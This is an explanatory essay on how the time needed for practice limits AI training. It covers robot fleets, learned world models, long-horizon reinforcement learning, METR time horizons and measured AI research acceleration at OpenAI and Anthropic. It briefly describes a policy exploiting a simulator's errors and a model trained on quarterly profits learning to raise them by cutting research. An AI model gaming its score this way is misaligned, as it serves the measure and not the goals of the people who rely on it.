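Developers can limit the loss by sending out new parameters often. In the *SOP* system, an update typically reaches the robots within seconds or tens of seconds, and each robot switches to it between attempts. So on tasks that last a few minutes, most robots use parameters that are only slightly out of date.

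The 96-robot system also lets robots run different versions of the policy, so none has to wait for the slowest machine. Much of the data therefore comes from older versions. This does little harm because the policy imitates only successful attempts, and a movement that got a phone into its box is usually worth copying whichever version produced it.

### Simulators learned from data

If engineers can't write an accurate simulator for handling objects, a neural network might learn to simulate it instead. Such a network, called a world model, predicts what will happen next, such as what a camera will show after a robot moves its arm. Many copies of a policy can practise on these predictions at once, as fast as the chips can run, and nobody has to work out the equations for friction.

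In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used this method on a four-legged robot. Starting on its back, the robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, with no other simulator and no earlier training. As it moved, the computer used the new data to improve the world model and trained the policy on movements simulated by that model. When the researchers then pushed the robot, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get back up.

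A learned simulator is least accurate where it has little data. Its errors also add up, because each prediction starts from the one before. If every step had a 99 percent chance of being accurate enough, a sequence of 100 steps would stay accurate only 37 percent of the time. The policy may also learn to exploit the errors, such as by relying on a grip that works only in the simulator. The Berkeley robot could correct such mistakes quickly because it always took another real step within moments.

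World models therefore reduce the need for real practice but don't eliminate it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's objection to driving simulators also applies, since learning an accurate world model is much of the original problem. But the model can learn from recordings that contain no practice. Dyna Robotics trained its system to predict both the next video frame and the next movement, and says that 13 minutes of further data were enough to teach a pair of robot hands to twist open a bottle cap.

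An inaccurate simulator can still be useful for showing a robot what to do. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) describes a model trained without simulated data. For some tasks, a single demonstration recorded in a simulator was enough for the model to perform the task on a real robot. The simulator didn't need to simulate friction accurately because the model had already learned from real recordings how objects behave.

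### Learning more from less

A learner that needs less experience saves as much time as one that gets it faster:

practice time = experience needed / experience gathered per hour

Sample efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of experience. Reducing the practice a robot needs from 1,000 hours to one saves as much time as running a simulator at 1,000 times real time, and it doesn't require a simulator.

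Generalist measured the effect with GEN-1, a model it trained on half a million hours of recordings of people and then gave about an hour of robot data for each new task. On tasks such as folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums, GEN-1 succeeded 99 percent of the time on average. The company's previous model averaged 64 percent on the same tasks, and a version with no earlier training averaged 19 percent. These are the company's own figures, and it says some other tasks fell short of 99 percent.

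GEN-1.5 needed even less data for short, simple tasks such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. With one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds and no change to its parameters, it succeeded 59 percent of the time across ten tasks. With five minutes of data and ten updates, it reached 83 percent. The updates changed the parameters by less than 0.15 percent, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill.

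Much of this efficiency comes from the model's earlier experience. If GEN-1 learned only one task, the total would be half a million hours of earlier data plus one hour on the task. Spread over 10,000 tasks, the earlier data would come to 50 hours per task, about as much practice as a teenager needs to learn to drive.

The saving is smaller for tasks that have little in common with the recordings, and one demonstration helps little with work that takes days. Fast learning at the end also doesn't mean that the whole project was fast. GEN-1.5 can learn a simple skill from five minutes of data, but its training had been running for more than eight months, and Generalist had spent two years building the system that supplied its data.

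## Training on tasks that take hours or days

The robots in the fleet experiments finished each attempt within minutes, so their shared policy could improve many times a day. Much of the work that general AI would have to do takes longer. A programmer may spend three days tracking down a bug in a large system before a test shows whether the fix works. A task's horizon is how long it runs before anyone can score the result. Long horizons slow reinforcement learning because an attempt can't change the model until it is scored.

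### How long a thousand updates take

If the computer waits for a whole batch of attempts to finish before each update, the practice takes at least this long:

minimum practice time = number of updates × length of an episode

| Length of an episode | 1,000 updates | 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 7 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 417 days |
| 27 hours | 3.1 years | 31 years |
| 30 days | 82 years | 820 years |

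Extra chips help only by allowing larger batches, up to the critical batch size. Christiano estimates 10,000 one-hour episodes in a row, which would take the 417 days shown in the second row.

The 27-hour figure in the third row comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

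This progress is faster than the simplest form of the formula allows. A thousand updates on 27-hour episodes would take three years, but the rise from one hour to 27 hours took only 20 months. Developers must have either needed far fewer updates on very long episodes or used episodes much shorter than 27 hours.

### Human hours and machine hours

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long a model works on it. METR pays experienced professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

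AI agents are typically several times as fast as people on tasks they complete, according to METR. They look up less information, and they often write a program in one attempt where a person would revise it repeatedly. If a model works five times as fast as a person, a task that takes a person 27 hours takes the model 5.4 hours, and a thousand updates take 225 days instead of three years.

METR counts work as a single long task only if it can't be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would therefore count as one-hour tasks. Fixing a complex program is a long task if each repair reveals the next fault. So the rise in time horizons shows progress on work whose steps depend on one another.

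The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and it has since added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data on how long people took to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

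### Updating without waiting for every attempt

Waiting for the slowest attempt wastes a lot of time. Suppose a developer runs 100 attempts at once, and 95 take one hour while five take five hours. If the developer updates the model only after the whole batch finishes, updates come five hours apart, and most of the machines sit idle for four of those hours.

Asynchronous training avoids this by starting a new attempt as soon as an old one ends and updating the model whenever 100 results have arrived. The average attempt takes 1.2 hours, so an update happens about every 1.2 hours, four times as often as before. Google's test of agent training in November 2026 used a similar overlap.

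Stopping the slow attempts would also speed up the updates, but it would remove many of the attempts at the hardest tasks. The model would then get little practice at the long tasks the developer wants it to learn.

With 1,000 attempts in progress, 100 results arrive about every seven minutes, so updates can come much closer together than the length of an attempt. The disadvantage is that the results are out of date. An attempt that took an hour began about eight updates ago, and learning from it may correct mistakes that the model no longer makes. If the training method can use results that are at most k updates old, the minimum becomes

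minimum practice time = number of updates × length of an episode / k

If training makes k = 8 updates in the time one episode takes, a thousand updates on full 27-hour episodes would take 141 days. The right value of k depends on the method. Recent results probably matter more for a method that also learns from failures than for one that imitates only successes, like the method used in the system with 96 robots.

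Training on live use works in much the same way. A company's customers supply the tasks, and the company scores the model's work by their reactions, such as whether a programmer keeps or deletes the code it suggests. If customers finished 100,000 one-hour tasks a day, a batch of 1,000 results would arrive every 14 minutes, but each result would still come from a version of the model that was at least an hour old. A company with a popular product can therefore update its model very often on work that people judge immediately. If code that customers accept today fails in six months, the company has to wait six months to find out, however many customers it has.

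### Scores along the way

Many long tasks can be partly scored before they end. If a program has six parts, each with its own test, the computer can score the first part while the model works on the second, and can update the parameters before the whole program is finished.

However, partial scores can mislead. A design that quickly passes the first five tests may make the sixth impossible to pass, and a model trained on the early scores will learn to choose that design. Someone also has to write the tests, which is easier for software than for a legal strategy.

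The next table combines these ways of saving time, using invented but plausible numbers. Its third row assumes the model can learn most of what it needs from shorter tasks.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Time for 1,000 updates |
|---|---|
| Each task takes the model 27 hours | 1,125 days |
| The model works five times as fast as a person | 225 days |
| 900 updates use one-hour tasks and only 100 use 27-hour tasks | 30 days |
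| Each long task gives six usable scores along the way | 11 days |

None of these savings requires faster chips, although faster chips would shorten the time the model spends computing in each attempt. The largest saving comes from practising mostly on short tasks.

### What long tasks do to the cost of training

Long attempts also use more computation. Cotra built this into her 2020 forecast, the one that contains the lifetime anchor, through a quantity she called the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience needed, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds, each of which is roughly the experience that a person has in one second. The forecast then multiplied three numbers:

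training computation = computation per subjective second × effective horizon length × number of samples

Predicting the next word has an effective horizon of about a second, because each prediction can be checked against the text immediately. Learning a skill with an effective horizon of 27 hours would take the same model about 97,000 times as much computation for the same number of samples. Cotra considered horizons from one second to about 32 years, so her estimate of the computation needed could change a billionfold depending on the horizon.

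The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A chess game may last for hours, but a player who loses the queen for nothing usually finds out within a move or two. Partial scores shorten the effective horizon in the same way.

The philosopher Toby Ord reached a similar conclusion in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compared estimates of how much information a model can learn from each token in the two main kinds of training. The estimates are in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

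When a model learns to predict text, every token gives it a correct answer to learn from. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. A model that already predicts well learns less from each token, because it usually gave the correct one a high probability. Ord estimates that the model learns about 3 bits per token for most of the training. As a check, he divided the storage capacity of GPT-4's parameters, about 3 × 10^13 bits, by its roughly 10^13 training tokens, which also gave 3 bits per token.

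In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets any answer. If it passes with probability p, the score provides

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A pass-or-fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes one time in ten, and 0.08 bits when it passes one time in a hundred.

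| Kind of training | Tokens per score | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 1 | about 3 |
| Reasoning problems | 10,000 | at most 0.0001 |
| Long software tasks | 1,000,000 | at most 0.000001 |

Ord based the second row on DeepSeek-R1, an open model that used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on each competition mathematics problem. The third row is a guess about o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, working on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. The guess may be too high, because a million tokens would take more than five hours at 50 tokens a second, and METR says agents usually finish sooner than people.

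Even if the guess is ten times too high, the difference is still enormous. But this difference is in the maximum a model could learn, and Ord cautions that models may not learn everything available in either case. Some bits are also more useful than others. Much of the information in text, such as the exact wording of a hasty website comment, has little value, whereas the result of a task is almost always relevant to how to do that task.

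Ord's estimate also measures computation, not calendar time. A thousand attempts run in parallel can provide a thousand bits in the time that one attempt takes. A developer with enough money can therefore make up for the little information in each attempt by running many at once, but still has to wait for them to finish.

### Why progress did not slow down

These arguments suggested that AI progress would slow as developers moved to longer tasks. In the first question of his *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, in April 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why it had not slowed. He recalled two reasons for expecting a slowdown. One was that a model might have to do days of work before it got a score, and so would learn less from each unit of computation. The other was that developers had already increased the computation for reinforcement learning many times over and could not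 soon do so again on the same scale.

The second reason is that scaling up reinforcement learning provided a one-time gain. It was a small fraction of the cost of training OpenAI's first reasoning models, so a developer could multiply it by ten and barely increase the total. Once it accounts for half the cost, multiplying it by ten makes training 5.5 times as expensive. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, therefore predicted that growth in time horizons would slow that year or the next. Horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months. They were still growing at that rate in November, so the slowdown had not yet appeared.

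One answer to Patel is that developers got more out of the same computation. Sean Goedecke argues in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* that simple mistakes often determine how efficient complicated software is. He repeats a story that GPT-4's first training run added up many small values in a number format that was too coarse, which can ruin the result. Fixing a few such errors could more than make up for the extra computation that long tasks require.

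Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning itself has become more efficient. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, cites an experiment in which a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each increase in computation. The experiment was far smaller than a leading model's training run.

Newer models also reach the same result with fewer tokens. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same result. If both models wrote at the same speed, the newer one would finish its attempts almost nine times as fast, which would shorten the wait for a score and reduce the cost.

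Another answer is that reinforcement learning now starts from better models. An attempt at a task provides almost no information on average if the model succeeds once in a thousand tries, but a full bit if it succeeds half the time. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks near the model's time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Only the tasks with mixed results would be useful for a training method that compares good and bad attempts at the same task. A better starting model moves some of the tasks that always fail into that group.

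Longer tasks may also require traits, such as persistence, that a model needs to learn only once. Goedecke cites a study which concluded that models could not reason through the larger versions of a puzzle in which a player moves disks between pegs. He thinks the models did not attempt these versions because they required hundreds of moves. He suspects that practice on longer tasks mainly taught models not to give up. If so, this training would help with tasks of any length.

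Redwood Research's *trust me bro just one more rl scale* argues more generally that steady trends in AI come from many separate advances. Each can look large enough to speed up progress, but without them progress would have slowed. By that reasoning, the horizon problem may have been real all along, with developers finding improvements quickly enough to offset it and keep the rate of progress steady.

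Outsiders can't say how much each answer contributed, because the companies rarely publish how much computation they spend on reinforcement learning. AI's own help with the work may also be a cause. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions METR's suggestion that this help could be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. The claim that skills carry over from short tasks to long ones is easier to check, because researchers have tested it on open models.

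### From short problems to long ones

*H1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) built long problems by chaining short ones from a collection of school mathematics questions. In one chain, the first question asks how much a babysitter earned, the second uses that amount in the price of a wallet, and the third uses the second answer as the number of pages in a letter. The computer checks only the final number, so a mistake anywhere in the chain usually means the model gets no reward.

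The starting model, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, solved 82.8 percent of the single questions. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 0.828², or 68.6 percent, of the two-question chains, but it solved only 35.1 percent. The model evidently had trouble with something that single questions don't test, such as keeping track of an earlier result and using it correctly.

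The team then trained the model on chains of increasing length, from one question to five, with 200 updates at each length. For comparison, it used the same amount of computation to train one version only on single questions and another only on five-question chains. The table shows the percentage of chains that each version solved.

| Questions in the chain | Before training | Trained on single questions | Trained on chains of five | Trained on growing chains |
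|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8 | 86.8 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| 2 | 35.1 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 58.5 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21.4 | 20.4 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.2 |

Training only on the longest chains of questions failed even on chains of that length, because the model solved so few that it rarely got a reward. Lengthening the chains in stages worked better because each stage left the model able to solve more of the chains in the next. After training on chains of up to four questions, the model already solved 9.2 percent of the five-question chains, up from 3.6 percent at the start of training.

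A calculation shows why the order matters so much. Suppose a task has ten steps and an untrained model gets each right half the time. It completes all ten in one of every 1,024 attempts on average, so nearly every attempt is wasted. If it has already learned to get each of the first nine steps right 99 percent of the time, and still gets the tenth right half the time, it completes the task in 46 percent of attempts. That is close to 50 percent, the rate at which a pass-or-fail score is most informative.

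Motwani and colleagues proved, in a simplified model of learning, that the number of attempts needed for a useful update grows exponentially with the number of steps when training starts on the full task. Lengthening the task gradually reduces this to growth in proportion to the number of steps. Scoring every step has the same advantage, which supports the idea that scores along the way can replace some of the practice on short tasks.

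The skill also carried over to other problems. The model's score rose from 5.1 to 10.5 percent on a difficult mathematics competition and from 22.9 to 47.1 percent on logic puzzles. This is some evidence against Ord's suspicion that reinforcement learning produces narrow skills, though the score on geometry problems fell slightly.

*Reasoning Cache* tested a different way to prepare a model for long attempts by training it on short ones. The model writes for a while, summarises its progress, and continues from the summary instead of the full text, so each stretch of work stays short however long the whole attempt becomes. The researchers trained a model of 4 billion parameters with a limit of 16,000 tokens and then let it use 512,000, 32 times as many. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 40 to 70 percent.

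These experiments show that a model can do longer work than it has practised. But they used small models and problems with a single correct answer, and even the best version in the chain experiment failed nine in ten of the five-question chains. A week of engineering also requires the engineer to decide what the steps are, rather than just carry them out. The rise in METR's time horizons suggests that much larger models can learn to do this too, at least for software, but we can't tell from it how much practice on long tasks they needed.

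### Work with slow or unclear results

METR's tasks mostly cover software, machine learning and computer security. They come with clear instructions, and a program can usually score the result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates on tasks that the company's own researchers give to agents. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

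These figures imply that agents succeed 50 percent of the time on real research tasks of about two to three hours, around a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, argues that the gap is widening, since the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But success on longer research tasks is still rising quickly, having more than doubled in seven months.

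Missing context explains some of the gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's request may depend on last week's conversation or on unwritten habits. Scoring also explains some of it, since METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program ran tests on it.

Training models to choose a research direction is even harder, because a choice may take months to prove right or wrong, and people may still disagree about it. METR has begun to test this kind of judgement by asking models to design new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Even so, newer models such as Opus 5.5 now come out as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models are improving at work that nobody can score automatically, but METR expects the rate of improvement to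 remain hard to measure.

Running a firm for several years combines all these difficulties. The final result takes years to arrive, and it depends on customers, competitors and luck as well as the AI's decisions. If one attempt lasted three years, ten updates in a row would take 30 years, however many copies ran firms at the same time.

Quarterly profits provide a score sooner, but a manager can raise profits by cutting the research that later products depend on. A model trained only on quarterly profits could become very good at raising them this way.

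People learn to run firms without making hundreds of complete attempts. They practise on shorter jobs, such as hiring one employee or negotiating one contract, and study what happened to other companies. An AI could do the same, and could run many of those shorter jobs at once. But solving a chain of school problems is very different from running a company, and the experiments so far don't show how much of the skill would carry over.

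## Experiments and the pace of AI research

To test an idea for a better training method, developers usually have to train a model and wait for the results. Most training runs are therefore experiments, and developers never release the resulting models. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models.

### The research loop

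Research on training methods is a loop in which a researcher has an idea, writes the code, runs it, reads the result and chooses the next idea. Suppose the idea is to remove near-duplicate documents from the training text. Planning the test takes two hours and writing the code takes eight. Training two small models, one with the duplicates and one without, takes ten hours, and interpreting the results takes four.

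| Change | Plan | Code | Run | Read | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 8 | 10 | 4 | 24 |
| Chips ten times faster | 2 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| An AI agent writes the code | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 16.5 |
| Both | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 7.5 |

The two changes together make the loop 3.2 times as fast, and reading the results then takes more than half of the remaining time.

A researcher can also run ten experiments at once to answer ten questions they already have, but this doesn't help with questions that arise only from the results.

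Most experiments use small models, because a full-size run takes months. This works as long as whatever helps a small model also helps a large one, but a method that beats another on small models can do worse than it on large ones. Small models may also fail a test so completely that no change makes a visible difference, as the Olmo team found with mathematics and code. Some faults, such as sudden instability during a run, may appear only at full size.

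A model's error tends to fall with the computation C used to train it, roughly according to

error = a × C^(−b)

Suppose method A has a = 3.0 and b = 0.05, while method B has a = 3.3 and b = 0.06. If C = 1 is the smallest experiment, the errors are:

| Computation | Error with A | Error with B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.50 |
| 14,000 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.44 |

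A developer who compared methods A and B only at the smallest size would choose A and end up with a worse large model. Developers usually guard against this by training models of several sizes with each method and extending the trend. B's error is 10 percent higher than A's at the smallest size but only 5 percent higher with a hundred times the computation, which suggests that B will have the lower error at a large enough size. But random differences between runs can hide this trend, and the larger runs cost far more. Faster chips shorten all of these runs, but they don't make small runs better predictors of large ones.

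### Autoresearch

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a project in which an AI agent runs experiments by itself. The agent changes the code that trains a small language model, runs it for about five minutes on a single graphics chip, and keeps the change if the model's score improves. It ran about twelve experiments an hour. Over roughly two days, it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11 percent faster.

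About 97 percent of the attempts failed, which hardly mattered because each took only five minutes. If each run had lasted five hours, 700 in a row would have taken nearly five months.

The method needs a quick numerical score because the agent has to decide after every run whether to keep the change. A computer can measure within moments how well a model predicts unfamiliar text, and a lower error is always better. Judging 700 results by hand, at an hour each, would take one person more than 17 working weeks.

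The score also has to be precise. Twenty improvements that add up to 11 percent are worth about half a percent each on average. Two runs of identical code can differ by that much if they start from different random numbers. An agent that tries 700 changes will therefore find some that look good only by luck, so somebody has to retest the changes that seem to help.

### What agents do at OpenAI

Researchers at large companies give agents a much wider range of work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks had doubled to 46 percent between March and October, and it broke the results down by kind of work. The table combines figures from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour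 research tasks*. The categories vary in breadth.

| Kind of work | Tasks agents completed |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing software for running finished models | 25% |

Agents are good at monitoring training runs, which saves time when a run fails overnight. They are much worse at building the environments in which models practise, and developers need more of these environments as they train models on longer tasks. The success rates also depend on which tasks people give the agents, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

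AI agents have sped up the coding part of AI research. TechRadar reports that researchers can now test an experimental tool in one day instead of several. But work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

OpenAI's researchers credited humans with most of the central ideas behind the company's latest models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some researchers who work on training from recorded data said they had developed ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ones.

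The work agents do has grown far more than the pace of progress. Their daily work per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days, an elevenfold increase. OpenAI tracks its progress with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. By that measure, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's pace is only about 17 percent faster. The two figures cover different models and periods, so the comparison is rough.

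### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR estimated a larger acceleration at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush, Parker Whitfill and Hjalmar Wijk, concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

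Anthropic's models gained points on the company's version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the central measurement in a METR study described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. The study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks.

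The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. This last figure may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its competitors do. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration for several reasons, including an unusually slow start at Anthropic, but it also notes that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

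METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for most of it, perhaps 80 percent, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps people with their work and makes few important contributions on its own.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the first author of the 2018 paper on batch sizes, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but defended them as the right choice. Still,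 METR took no payment, saw the data, and reached a conclusion that surprised several people who follow the subject. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger thezvi.

Development cycles also seem to have shortened. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that METR's report covers three unreleased Anthropic models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. In early 2025, leading developers released new frontier models one to two years apart. The comparison isn't exact, because most companies train more models than they release. Anthropic may also have trained the three models at the same time or built one from another.

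The company's own staff report much larger productivity gains. Those who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR calls such estimates hard to interpret.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If coding made up a third of the work, for instance, a standard economic formula would give 8^(1/3), or a doubling of output. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone make researchers more than twice as productive, but he assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree.

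### Getting more from each experiment

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist manipulation. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. To separate its judgement from its coding ability, a separate coding agent, the same one every time, wrote and ran the programs.

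Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 chip, within a limit of 120 hours on the clock. At least two experts tried each problem under the same conditions, 24 experts in all, and the best human attempt became the standard. The compute multiplier is then

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours, to reach the same score

The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning that on average it needed about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert did in 40. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results varied so much between problems. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

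Each attempt used one chip and ran one experiment at a time, so the multiplier measures time saved on the same hardware. It doesn't measure a saving in chips, because more chips only allow more experiments at once.

Models have become very quick at reaching good solutions, but the quality of their best solutions has improved much more slowly. The quality of a model's best solution relative to the expert's, regardless of how long the model took, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

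They may also have succeeded without much originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 solutions by novelty, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts did no better on this measure. Ninety-two percent of their solutions followed known recipes or combined known methods, and the other 8 percent modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to produce results.

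The best experts were better than Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from luck. They began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

All eight problems came with a reliable score, usually available in under ten minutes. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn also made a version without the score, so a model had to devise its own measure of progress. On these versions, the multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. With only four problems, either drop could be due to chance. But both multipliers fell by about half, as one would expect if part of the models' skill lay in responding to a clear score.

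### Whether computation sets the limit

The main argument that computation, rather than the supply of researchers, limits the pace of AI research is that a company can start a thousand more AI agents in an afternoon but can't buy a thousand times as many chips.

Suppose a final training run occupies a company's whole cluster for 90 days, and an experiment needs 1 percent as much computation to predict the result reliably. Each experiment occupies the whole cluster for 0.9 days, or a tenth of it for nine days. The company can complete about 400 experiments a year, no matter how many agents propose them. If it doubles its cluster to double the size of the final run, the experiments double in size too, and it can still complete only about 400 a year.

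OpenAI has published survey results that give some idea of how scarce computation is. It asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's computation or a larger share, 40 percent, of its people. If losing 30 percent of its computation would slow a team by at most 30 percent, their answer on computation implies that agents make the team at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. The question was hypothetical and covered only a short period, and a team might value its agents more if it had time to reorganise around them.

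If AI made staff 12 times as productive but only doubled the pace of progress, as Anthropic's figures suggest, then by Amdahl's law about 45 percent of the work did not speed up at all. Even if the rest of the work took no time, the pace could rise to only 2.2 times the old rate. That ceiling depends heavily on the staff's own guesses about their productivity. If they were only three times as productive, the ceiling would be four times the old rate. The work that did not speed up may not all have been waiting for chips.

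METR looked directly for bottlenecks and saw no convincing evidence that computation for experiments, or any other main input, would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. It was not very confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Anthropic also redacted the evidence for the conclusion.

TasteVal suggests that the limit may be less strict than it looks, because a fixed cluster caps the number of experiments but not how much researchers learn from each. If better choices made each experiment 2.3 times as useful, researchers would learn as much from 400 experiments as they now do from about 920. Models can also think for longer before they use the chips. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working on its plans while experiments ran, its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 and the total cost rose by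 about half. However, the interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

Over the next year, a shortage of chips looks more likely to reduce the acceleration than to stop it. What happens after that depends on whether the largest experiments are necessary. TasteVal can't test this because it uses only one chip.

### Retraining from scratch

If AI systems eventually do all AI research, their discoveries might make them better at research, so that they make further discoveries faster. A software intelligence explosion is progress of this kind that accelerates while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. One objection is that a discovery about training improves the AI only after someone trains a new model with it, which takes months.

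Suppose a model generation takes nine months of research followed by three months of training, and each generation does research twice as fast as the last.

| Generation | Months, if runs always take three months | Months, if runs halve too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 0.75 |

If every training run takes three months, no cycle can be shorter than that. Progress speeds up for a while and then settles at a steady pace. To keep progress accelerating, developers also have to shorten the runs.

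Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated how much the need to retrain models would delay the acceleration of AI progress. Without retraining, he estimates, software would have to double in efficiency about five times, a 32-fold improvement, before the pace of progress doubled, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, training time must also halve, so developers need one more doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. If one doubling were enough without retraining, two would be needed with it, so the delay matters most in the most extreme scenarios.

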